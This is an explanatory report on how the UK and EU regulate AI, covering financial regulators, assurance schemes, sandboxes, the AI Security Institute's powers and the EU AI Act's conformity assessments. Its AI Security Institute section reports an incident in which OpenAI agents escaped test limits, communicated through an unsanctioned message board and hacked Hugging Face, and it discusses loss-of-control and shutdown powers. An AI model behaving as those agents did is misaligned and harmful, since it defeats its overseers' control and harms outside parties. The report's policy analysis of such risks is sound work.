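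There are also gaps. A discrimination claim depends on comparing how the model treats different applicants, which an explanation of one refusal does not show. The special rights for automated decisions no longer apply if an employee meaningfully reviews each application, even if the employee nearly always agrees with the model. A supplier of credit models could also avoid its responsibilities by wrongly classing itself as a "processor", a company that only handles data on a client's instructions. When the ICO audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools, it found that several had done this.

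When the ICO looked inside the recruitment systems it audited, it found that some let employers filter candidates by protected characteristics and some inferred candidates' gender or ethnicity without their knowledge, according to Bird & Bird. The ICO made about 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them. But the audits were voluntary, so a supplier with something to hide could have declined.

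The FCA and the PRA can require a firm to obtain a report from an outside expert under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The regulator approves or appoints the expert, and the firm pays in both cases. A financial regulator could therefore order an independent test of the loan model without any new law. If it also appointed the expert, the arrangement would be closer to the Gujarat reforms than anything in the government's assurance roadmap. However, regulators use this power for particular concerns, not as a routine check on every model.

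### Whether regulators can do the work

A year before the white paper, the government's Office for AI commissioned a study of whether regulators were ready for AI. The study, the Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), drew on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and sectors. It found that many regulators were at an early stage and that they faced similar obstacles, including limited knowledge and skills, poor coordination and a lack of money. Interviewees said it was hard to attract and keep AI specialists. Existing cooperation groups covered only some regulators and had no reliable funding.

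The study proposed a shared hub that would train staff, build AI tools for regulators and look for gaps between their remits. Regulators could choose whether to join, and an independent centre of AI expertise would run the hub. The Turing Institute fits that description rather well, so it had an interest in the recommendation. The white paper instead placed its central support, such as monitoring risks across sectors, inside government. The study's interviews record what staff thought they lacked, which may differ from what they would need to investigate a particular model. Still, regulators' admissions of weakness are fairly persuasive evidence that the weaknesses existed.

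In February 2024, the government announced £10 million to help regulators develop AI skills and tools. Divided equally among a dozen regulators, that would be about £830,000 each, enough to employ eight specialists for one year if each cost £100,000. In May 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee judged the sum clearly insufficient. In January 2025, the Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, still called on ministers to fund regulators' AI capabilities and described some of the needs as urgent.

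Regulators' resources differ greatly. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a data and technology unit of 80 people. The FCA and the PRA charge fees to the firms they oversee, so they can raise money for new work more easily than a body that depends on a government grant. The EHRC depends on such a grant and has some of the weakest finances, although it has the clearest responsibility for discrimination in the loan example. It reported in 2024 that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2016, while inflation reduced what it could buy.

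Regulators need the right powers as well as skilled staff. The CMA opened merger investigations into five partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. According to Bird & Bird, the CMA concluded that it lacked jurisdiction to examine four of the five in depth. It cleared the fifth, between Microsoft and Inflection AI. A newer legal test, not yet in force at the time, might have covered the Amazon deal.

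Bird & Bird's survey of the position in early 2026 found little enforcement aimed at AI. Neither the FCA nor the energy regulator, Ofgem, had taken any such action. Ofcom had fined the operator of an AI "nudification" site, but for failing to check users' ages, a duty that applies to such sites whether or not they use AI. Regulators may have found few serious breaches, preferred to give advice, or lacked the means to spot violations, and the number of fines alone does not show which.

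### "Wait and see" in finance

Finance is the best place to test the sector-based approach, because its regulators are well funded and its firms took up AI early. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) cites a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England in which about 75% of firms used AI, and an official survey of the wider economy in which 21% of finance and real estate firms did. The second survey probably included many more small firms, which adopt AI less often.

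In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA of taking a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It asked the regulators to run stress tests built around AI, and the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on which managers should answer for harm. It also asked the Treasury to designate by then the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties", which would put them under the financial regulators' oversight.

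The replies appeared in April in the Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2026). According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, the Treasury said that existing rules oblige firms to manage the risks of AI, and that it expected to make its first designations that year. The Bank rejected the "wait-and-see" label, citing its model risk principles, which it planned to build on during 2026, and the PRA's decision to raise AI in its discussions with firms. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. The Bank was also developing simulations to find out when AI trading agents might all buy or sell at once and make a crisis worse.

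The FCA cited its contact with industry, its testing schemes and a 2024 paper on how its rules apply to AI. It had also commissioned the Mills Review of how AI will affect retail finance into the 2030s.

The Bank has a fair point that it was doing more than waiting, but most of the activity in these replies is research, conversations and help for firms that want to experiment. Simulating how trading agents behave is useful, but a stress test would measure whether particular banks could cope. The rejected loan applicant still could not learn from the replies whether anyone had checked the lender's model. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has said it will "not come after you every time something goes wrong" and will worry about egregious failures that firms do not deal with. That may encourage useful experiments, but it makes the FCA more dependent on firms to find and fix their own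 mistakes.

Evidence from firms supports part of the committee's case. Firms consulted for the adoption plan said they liked the existing approach and did not want separate AI rules. They also said that guidance was scattered, that sandbox places were limited, and that they needed a more practical account of how the Consumer Duty and the rules on model risk apply to AI. The plan recommends a single source of guidance covering all the relevant regulators. The FCA has been collecting examples of good and bad practice and aims to publish them by the end of 2026.

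The plan also describes a problem that better guidance for banks would not solve. Only about 9% of UK adults get regulated financial advice, while around 26% trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to take out a loan may get what looks like personal advice, but without the standards that apply to regulated advisers or any way to claim compensation. The plan asks the FCA to review the effects and then work with the government on a response.

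The plan also recommends a voluntary, industry-led certification scheme for companies that supply AI to banks, which would create work for the assurance market. At present each bank sends these suppliers its own questionnaires. Under the scheme, a qualified third party would assess suppliers against agreed standards for matters such as security, reliability and data protection. Regulators might then accept the certificate as evidence of basic checks, though each bank would stay responsible for how it used the model.

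This scheme is more likely than many others to produce honest assessments, because banks lose money when a supplier's model fails and so have a reason to want the truth. Much would still depend on whether the banks or the suppliers chose and paid the assessors. A certificate for a general-purpose model would also be weak evidence of how well a loan system that a bank had built on top of it works.

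### Critical third parties

If many banks run their loan models on the same cloud service, one failure could stop all of them from lending. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 therefore lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that the detailed rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no supplier until the Treasury had designated one.

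The Treasury named the first four critical third parties in July 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists them as the British or European arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, bringing the total to nine. The government expects the number to remain small.

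The FCA, the PRA and the Bank oversee these suppliers jointly. They can demand information, assess how well a supplier would cope with disruption, and make and enforce rules for it. Suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. They must also follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*.

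The Treasury met the committee's deadline for cloud companies, but it is less clear that it did so for AI. None of the nine companies is mainly a developer of AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell access to AI models through their cloud businesses, so some AI services could fall under the regime if financial firms come to depend on them. Even then, regulators would check resilience, meaning whether the service keeps running and recovers quickly from a failure. Those checks would not cover a loan model that runs reliably but discriminates against one postcode, which remains the bank's responsibility.

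The first designation came three years after the Act, and the regulators have not yet settled who will pay for the oversight. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that they are taking views on this until 19 January 2027. The regime covers only finance, while the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill deals with technology suppliers to other essential services.

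### Cooperation between regulators

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the FCA, the ICO, the CMA and Ofcom. It has no enforcement powers, and each member still makes its own decisions. Its 2025/26 work plan included finding out how the four sets of rules apply to AI and resolving conflicts between them. In October 2025, the DRCF asked businesses what makes the rules hard to follow when they use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

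In April 2024 the forum also opened an AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot with about £2 million in government funding. A company whose question fell within the remit of at least two members could submit it to the hub and get one informal, joint reply. For example, a lender could have asked how to reconcile the Consumer Duty with the rules on automated decisions.

But the lender could not have got a complete answer about the refused loan, because the Bank of England and the EHRC are not members of the DRCF. The Turing researchers had found the same weakness in 2022, when existing groups covered only parts of the regulatory landscape. In July 2026 financial firms were still complaining of scattered guidance. Things might be worse without the DRCF, but its four members cannot by themselves solve a problem that involves other regulators.

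### Sandboxes and the AI Growth Lab

Several regulators run sandboxes, in which companies test AI under supervision. Most help companies follow existing law. The government now wants sandboxes that would change the law for the companies taking part.

| Scheme | Run by | What companies get | Does it relax the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Sandbox | FCA | Data, computing power and advice for early experiments | No |
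| AI Live Testing | FCA | Support for testing AI tools in real conditions | No |
| AI Airlock | Medicines regulator | Expert help with showing that a medical product meets the rules | No |
| Advisory AI Growth Lab | Government and sector regulators | Joint advice on existing rules | No |
| Sandboxes under the planned Regulating for Growth Bill | Government, with regulators | Trials on real customers under altered rules | Yes, temporarily |

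The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, in which specialists from the MHRA, the NHS and UK Approved Bodies examine real AI medical devices to find where the usual ways of proving a device safe do not suit AI. Approved Bodies are independent organisations that assess riskier devices before companies can sell them. One difficulty is that a manufacturer may want to update its model after approval. The MHRA is preparing guidance on plans in which manufacturers set out future changes in advance, so that an update need not invalidate the earlier assessment. According to Bird & Bird, the Airlock's second phase was under way in early 2026.

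Medical devices also show how a sector regulator can create demand for third-party assurance. Manufacturers can generally declare that their own Class I devices, the lowest risk class, meet the rules, but devices in higher classes need assessment by an Approved Body. The MHRA proposes moving some software, including AI, out of Class I, which would extend this existing requirement to products that only their makers now check.

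The AI Growth Lab is meant to work across the economy. In its call for evidence, which ran until January 2026, the UK government argued that outdated rules were keeping useful products from the public. It noted that 60% of businesses replying to another recent call for evidence had named regulation as a barrier to adopting AI. Businesses frustrated by regulation were probably more likely to reply, so the true share may be lower. According to the law firm RPC's summary, *UK proposes AI Growth Lab*, the government was considering either one central Lab under its own control or several Labs led by regulators.

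An advisory version of the AI Growth Lab launched first, in June 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) dates the launch to 9 June and says the Lab can explain how existing rules apply but cannot make or enforce rules. Howard Kennedy's *The UK's AI Growth Lab* says that the Ministry of Justice is leading the Lab's work in the legal sector.

A Lab that relaxes rules needs an Act of Parliament. In a House of Lords exchange in March (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the Conservative peer Lord Holmes, who wanted one AI Bill for all sectors, welcomed the Lab but asked why the government was legislating on AI "Bill by Bill". The government went ahead with the Regulating for Growth Bill, which covers much more than AI, and in May included it in its plans for the parliamentary session.

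The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) explains how the powers would work. The government first identifies a law that stands in the way of an innovation, then legislates for a sandbox. Companies apply to join, agree the scope and safeguards, and test the product on the live market for a limited time, under supervision. The authorities can pause or stop a trial if risks emerge. If the results are good, ministers can propose legislation to make the legal change permanent for everyone.

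That last step is the most contentious. *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, a commentary by the City research group Long Finance, calls it potentially "the mother of all Henry VIII powers". Such powers let ministers change Acts of Parliament through secondary legislation, which normally gets far less scrutiny than a Bill. The commentator rather hopes the power will be that broad, because they see the present system as slow and averse to risk. People who value the protections in those Acts could reasonably want a narrower power.

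A trial can improve on the usual way of changing rules because it gives ministers evidence from real customers before they decide. But the evidence has to be sound, and a company that wants a rule abolished has an interest in the trial succeeding. In its guide, the government promises monitoring and evaluation but does not require an independent evaluator. If a lender tested a lighter version of the right to human review, for example, an outside body would need to check how many wrongly refused applicants got no remedy.

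The Bill would also strengthen regulators' duty to consider economic growth, according to Pinsent Masons. Ministers are trying to cut the administrative cost of regulation by 25% before the end of this Parliament, and in October they restored the Better Regulation Executive to oversee this. Cutting paperwork need not weaken protection, but a regulator short of AI specialists will have to choose between supervising trials, simplifying forms and investigating harm, and this programme favours the first two.

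HM Treasury promised in September, in *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026), that the sandbox powers would be ready to use in 2027. In late November, Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) still described the Bill as proposed.

The government has otherwise kept its 2023 approach. According to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026), the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, defended it in early December and rejected compulsory outside testing of AI systems before their release. He argued that tighter rules could make it harder for Britain to get access to the best American systems. But the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which oversees his department, had concluded in November, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), that Britain has no legislative framework for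 the safety of the most capable models and needs targeted new laws. Sector regulators can act against a bank that misuses such a model, but none has a general power to inspect the model before its developer releases it.

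## The UK AI Security Institute and the search for powers over AI developers

The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests the most capable AI models but needs the developers' permission to do so. It began inside DSIT and grew out of a £100 million taskforce that ministers launched in 2023. Since ministers reorganised the departments in 2026, it has published joint announcements with the Cabinet Office. Narayan, who reports to Parliament on its work, holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the new business department. No Act of Parliament created the institute, so a future government could shrink or close it without new legislation.

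Taxpayers fund the institute, and the extra £120 million announced in October 2026 is more than that first grant. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to the House of Commons on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the institute had more than 100 technical specialists. For comparison, the CMA's data and technology unit has 80 people and covers every market in the country.

The institute gets access to models through voluntary agreements. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release, but the promise had no legal force. In his statement, Narayan said ministers had spent recent weeks working with the developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release, which suggests that Britain could have lost it. Some of the talks took place at the United Nations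 General Assembly in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that the King held at Dumfries House in Scotland. The talks succeeded, and by mid-October the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Narayan said the institute's scientists were trying to identify risks early and to test the models' safeguards, but announced no results. Testers may also need a version of a model with its safeguards switched off to measure everything it can do, since criminals may find ways around those safeguards. If a developer keeps a model on its own servers, only the developer can supply that version, so a regulator with an ordinary subscription could not do the same work. If the institute finds a danger, it can brief ministers, but it cannot make the developer change or delay anything.

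### What developers can refuse

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that, as long as cooperation is voluntary, developers can release a model without showing it to the institute first, keep incidents to themselves, and carry on as planned if the government's view of a model's safety differs from their own. The committee calls the institute's work "invaluable" and wants to protect the cooperation behind it, but objects that a developer can stop cooperating when the public most needs it to continue.

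An incident in July 2026 shows why disclosure matters. During a test, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits placed on them, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the incident. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents, whether those requirements were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

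The public learned of the Hugging Face attack, which had a victim outside the company. A similar escape that harmed nobody outside the company might stay secret, even though it could reveal just as much about the model. Safety regulators in other industries collect reports of near misses for this reason.

Employees are another source of information. On 13 October, former OpenAI and Anthropic staff told the business committee about leaving over safety concerns. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), members immediately put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind and then questioned the institute and senior officials. A hearing like this can embarrass a company, but it depends on people willing to risk their careers and perhaps a lawsuit.

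### The October measures

The government announced a set of measures the day before that hearing. Most of them strengthen the state's own defences and place no new duties on developers.

The measure with the clearest results so far uses AI to find security flaws in government systems. When Narayan announced an urgent extension, two pilots had found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments, though the total does not show how many were serious.

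The government also began planning for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. The institute is working on this with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The Cabinet Office said such an incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. The plans were at an early stage, and the government did not say in the announcement who would be in charge during an incident.

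Narayan promised to explore how British expertise in hardware could help outsiders check developers' claims. Models are trained and run on chips, so outsiders could, in principle, check a company's account of its training runs against a tamper-resistant record of what the chips in a data centre had done. In his speech at Imperial College, Narayan added that the institute would help shape international technical standards. An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, which reports to the prime minister, leads the wider programme.

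Only one of the measures pointed towards legal duties. Ministers said they would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to address AI cyber risks and loss of control, where AI systems evade human oversight. They gave near-miss reporting as an example. Narayan's message to developers was still a request: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

### The amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

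The bill updates the rules that require essential services, such as hospitals, energy companies and water suppliers, to protect their computer systems. According to *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, the bill extends direct regulation to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers designated as critical. The critical third parties regime in finance works on a similar principle.

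On 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement, the government tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its stated purpose is to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow. The government also proposed limiting international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

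Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article for UnHerd, describes the amendment as going far beyond investigating accidents. On this account, the government would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests. It could impose sanctions on companies that refused.

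The bill could reach a foreign developer through its customers. Suppose a British energy company uses an AI agent to help balance its network, and the agent runs on an American model. The bill already covers the energy company. According to Smith, it could also cover the model and its developer as a critical supplier. The same could apply to the developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. That developer may have no contract with the energy company and may not know that the company uses its model.

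The possible penalties are less clear. BISI's *Proposal for New UK Cybersecurity Laws*, a research group's summary of the wider plans, gives a maximum fine of 4% of annual turnover, or £400 million for a developer with a turnover of £10 billion. But the summary covers the general cyber security regime, and the same maximum may not apply to every duty created under the AI amendment.

The bill was still before Parliament in late October. Smith expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine the clause in either House, because the government had introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments. Royal assent alone would not put the new power into use, because the government has said its AI measures need secondary legislation. Travers Smith notes that many of the bill's main reforms do too.

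The government's description and Smith's may both be accurate. A clause can give ministers wide powers that they intend to use narrowly, with the limits set later in regulations. Smith's criticism is most persuasive on procedure, because Parliament cannot normally amend regulations. Consultation would let developers comment on the limits, but it would not let members of Parliament rewrite them.

The complaint about breadth is harder to judge. A power that applied only to companies based in Britain would miss nearly all of the models that matter, since American and Chinese firms develop most of them. Investigators also need some discretion, because nobody can predict exactly what a new kind of incident will involve. Parliament could still have asked for limits in the bill itself, such as a requirement for reasonable suspicion or a right of appeal.

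The power may also be too narrow. If a developer comes within scope because an essential service relies on its model, that model is usually already on the market. The institute's tests are most useful before release, while the developer can still change or withhold the model. So the amendment, as Smith describes it, would help the government investigate an accident at the energy company but might not secure early access to the next model.

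### The ten gaps in "Guardrails for growth"

The business committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November, a month after the government tabled its amendment. It found ten gaps in how Britain manages the risks of AI:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. The state has no statutory power to obtain access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
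4. Controls are too weak on how developers train models, contain them and use them internally before release.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The state cannot restrict or halt the deployment of a model.
8. There are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. People harmed by AI lack adequate ways to hold someone liable and obtain a remedy.
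10. Whistleblowers lack sufficient protection.

Some of these gaps are connected. A power to halt deployment, for instance, needs a threshold for when to use it. Without one, if the institute found that a model could break into well-defended networks, a minister would have no agreed basis for deciding whether to stop it, restrict it or leave it alone.

The Hugging Face attack illustrates the fourth gap. The agents escaped during a test, so a law that applied only when a company released a model to the public would not have covered them. Developers also use new models for their own work before release, when few outsiders know what the models can do.

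A statutory right of access to models would spare the institute from negotiating for each new generation. But the institute needs versions without safeguards, technical support and honest answers about how a model was built, and a reluctant company could comply with an order while providing as little of this as possible. The power may work best as a fallback that sustains voluntary cooperation, because developers would know they could not refuse.

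The institute can download and test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but only after release, when nobody can recall the copies. The committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more of these models, and that the models' low price will probably speed up adoption. A British right of access would be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer with no business in Britain, which is one reason the committee also wants an international convention.

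The institute mainly finds out what a model can do, whereas an independent verifier would check a developer's statements, such as a claim that it protects a model from theft or ran certain tests before release. The verifier would need to see internal records and security arrangements as well as the model. Private auditors could do some of this work, so a legal requirement for verification would create the demand that Britain's assurance programme has lacked. The committee thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance.

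The public bodies that support this work also have to be independent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggested ARIA as a partner for research on verification. In her letter to Narayan, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford planned to remain ARIA's chair while taking a job with Anthropic, which she described as a global lobbying role. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what assessment the government had made of it. The conflict would be particularly awkward if ARIA funded research into how to check Anthropic's claims.

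**The power to halt deployment.** Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that in September ministers were already exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a more drastic version as an amendment to the cyber bill. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would allow regulations to give the secretary of state "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, the proposal targets catastrophic risks to people's lives, essential services or national security.

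A shutdown power would be useful if a dangerous system were running in a British data centre. It would be less useful against a model that British customers reach through servers in the United States, or against copies of an open-weight model on thousands of private machines. Closing a whole data centre could also cut off hospitals and other services that share it, so the option to stop a single AI system would matter a great deal. A power to halt deployment could work earlier, by preventing a developer from offering a model in Britain, but the government would have to act on a prediction of harm rather than respond to an emergency.

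The committee suggests filling the ten gaps by combining targeted legislation with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and international cooperation. It does not expect a single law to fill them all. It plans to gather evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain can secure during its G20 presidency in 2027.

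Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had reached a similar view of liability. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, found that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have less money and are in a worse position to spot a fault. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. It also found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI, so people can suffer harm that falls outside every regulator's remit and have no way to get redress.

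By convention, the government replies to a select committee within two months, so it has until mid-January 2027 to answer *Guardrails for growth*. Its position on one of the main points is already fairly clear, because in early December, two weeks after the report appeared, Reynolds rejected compulsory outside testing before release.

### Should the institute become a regulator?

If Parliament creates these powers, it must decide who will use them. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones would give them to the AI Security Institute. UK Parliament's list of proposed changes to the cyber bill includes his new clause on "standards, inspection and enforcement powers" for the institute.

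Giving the institute regulatory powers would have practical advantages. People who can test a frontier model are scarce, and the government already employs more than 100 of them in one place. A new regulator would have to compete with the institute for staff, and both would have to compete with the developers, which pay far more. A single body could also act on its own findings without first convincing another body.

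The business committee, by contrast, stresses that the institute is not a regulator. It says the government, which is accountable to Parliament, is responsible for deciding which risks society should accept. The institute would then supply the evidence, and a separate regulator could enforce the rules.

The best reason to keep the institute separate from the regulator is that developers may tell a research body things that they would not tell an inspector. An engineer who describes a strange result to the institute today does not expect a fine. An institute with enforcement powers might also be slow to admit that it had missed a danger in a model it had cleared. A separate regulator would have less reason to protect the institute's reputation.

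Separation would preserve that candour only if the institute could withhold some of what it learned from developers. If it had to pass everything on to the regulator, developers would be as guarded as they would be with an inspector. But the institute might then know about a serious danger that the regulator did not, if it were allowed to keep secrets. Parliament could allow confidential research in general but require the institute to report dangers above a set level, though someone would again have to define that level.

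### Would regulation delay access to new models?

The main argument against new powers is that developers might release their models later in Britain, or not at all. Smith points out that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. Delays could also harm security, because defenders who wait longer for AI tools have less time to repair flaws before attackers find them. In October, researchers used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is used by 70% of websites. The 1,352 vulnerabilities found in the government's own pilots also support this point.

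Smith cites a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, which compared model releases in Britain and the EU with those in the United States. Developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

The percentages do not show what caused the British delays, which Smith attributes to "regulatory friction". A company may launch later in one country because it is short of computing capacity, has not finished a translation or wants to try the product at home first. Privacy and online safety laws could also cause delays. Britain had no law on frontier models, so such a law cannot explain the British figure of 7%.

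The difference between Britain and the EU is more informative, because the EU has an AI Act. If the Act explained the whole difference, it would have affected about four in every 100 releases. The true effect could be smaller, because the EU also has stricter competition rules for large technology companies and many more languages. It could be larger if developers have launched late in Britain because they treat Europe as one market. The figures also count a delay of a few days the same as a refusal to release, and a minor update the same as a major new model. A rule that held back only one model in 100 would do serious harm if that model were the best available for cyber defence.

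The government may worry more about losing access altogether. Reynolds has already mentioned the risk to access, and Narayan's account of talks with the US government suggests that Washington has some influence over what the institute sees. A developer opposed to compulsory inspection could stop cooperating on testing and still sell its models in Britain. The institute would then have legal powers but get less practical help than it does now.

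The risk of delay depends heavily on how Parliament designs the power. The institute already tests some models before release without statutory power, so a legal right to do the same work need not add much time. Parliament could give it a fixed number of days for its tests, after which the developer could release the model unless ministers ordered otherwise. A duty to report incidents would cause even less delay, because it would apply only after something had gone wrong.

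## The European Union's AI Act: required assessments and the bodies that perform them

Unlike Britain, the European Union requires companies to assess some AI systems. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Before selling such a system in the EU, its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, which shows whether the system meets these requirements. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

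The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems have not started yet. In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

In most cases the provider can carry out the conformity assessment itself. The Act therefore creates a lot of demand for assessment but much less for third-party assurance.

### A hiring tool, step by step

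Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool wants to launch it in France in early 2028. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the rules the vendor would have to follow.

1. The vendor works out whether the tool is high-risk. An annex to the Act, Annex III, lists eight areas of use. One is employment, including tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates. A tool that performs only a narrow procedural task can escape the category, but one that profiles people cannot.
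2. It builds the tool to meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for how the company develops and checks its products.
3. It writes a technical file that explains how the tool works, which data it learned from, how the company tested it and where it may fail.
4. Its own staff check the quality system and the file against the requirements. The Act calls this "internal control".
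5. The vendor signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim. It then adds the CE mark, the same mark that appears on toys and electrical goods, and registers the tool in an EU database.
6. After the launch, it monitors how the tool performs and reports serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. A substantial change to the tool requires a new assessment.

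Nobody outside the vendor has to examine the tool at any of these steps. If the tool favours certain postcodes and the vendor's staff miss this, it goes on sale with a CE mark. An authority can ask for the technical file later, but it would first need a reason to do so.

The risk of a fine might not be enough to persuade the vendor to buy an outside audit. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and small companies face whichever is lower. If the vendor has a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine is €600,000. An audit that cut the chance of that fine by five percentage points would be worth €30,000, much less than the £60,000 it cost in the earlier example.

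### When an outsider must check

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Systems for hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing, migration or the courts | The provider |
| Biometric systems that identify people at a distance, categorise them or infer their emotions | The provider, if it applies harmonised standards in full; otherwise usually a notified body |
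| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own rules require, often a notified body |

A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessments. Many are commercial certification companies. Under the Act, they must be independent of the provider and may not sell it consulting services. They have much better access than British auditors, who depend on the client's goodwill. They can demand the provider's training and testing data, run their own tests, and examine the trained model if other methods are not enough.

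The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, which creates the same conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits. National authorities supervise notified bodies and can withdraw their designation, but the risk of auditors losing their licences did not prevent the corruption in Gujarat.

Under the Omnibus, the European Commission chooses the assessor for systems supervised by its AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. If one of these systems needs a third-party assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The provider still pays, and the Commission can take the work away from a body that does it badly. This arrangement is closer to the Gujarat reforms, but it will apply to few products. One example would be a face recognition system that a large AI developer had built on its own model.

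Another change in the Omnibus helps companies test for bias but may hinder outside auditors. A company that tests for ethnic bias usually needs sensitive data on ethnicity, like the British bank in the earlier example. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The European Union has now extended that permission to organisations that use these systems, and to other AI systems and models. But one condition bars "other parties" from accessing the data. A strict reading of this could stop an employer from giving the data to an independent auditor, who would then have to rely on the employer's own calculations.

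### Why standards matter so much

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, it requires training data to be "sufficiently representative" but does not specify a test for that. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, then reviews the results. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard that passes this review appears in the EU's Official Journal and gives a "presumption of conformity". This means authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

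Late standards also increase the demand for notified bodies. The provider of a face recognition system can do its own assessment only if it applies harmonised standards; otherwise it needs a notified body. Similarly, some product laws let manufacturers skip the notified body if they follow the relevant standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, also cover all the Act's requirements for the AI.

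The standards are very late. The first deadline was April 2025 and the second was August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which appeared on 30 July, reports that CEN and CENELEC have published one standard so far, on quality management. Publication alone doesn't give the presumption of conformity, because the Commission reviews the standard afterwards. The standard covers how a company manages its work, so, like ISO/IEC 42001, it cannot show that a particular hiring tool is fair.

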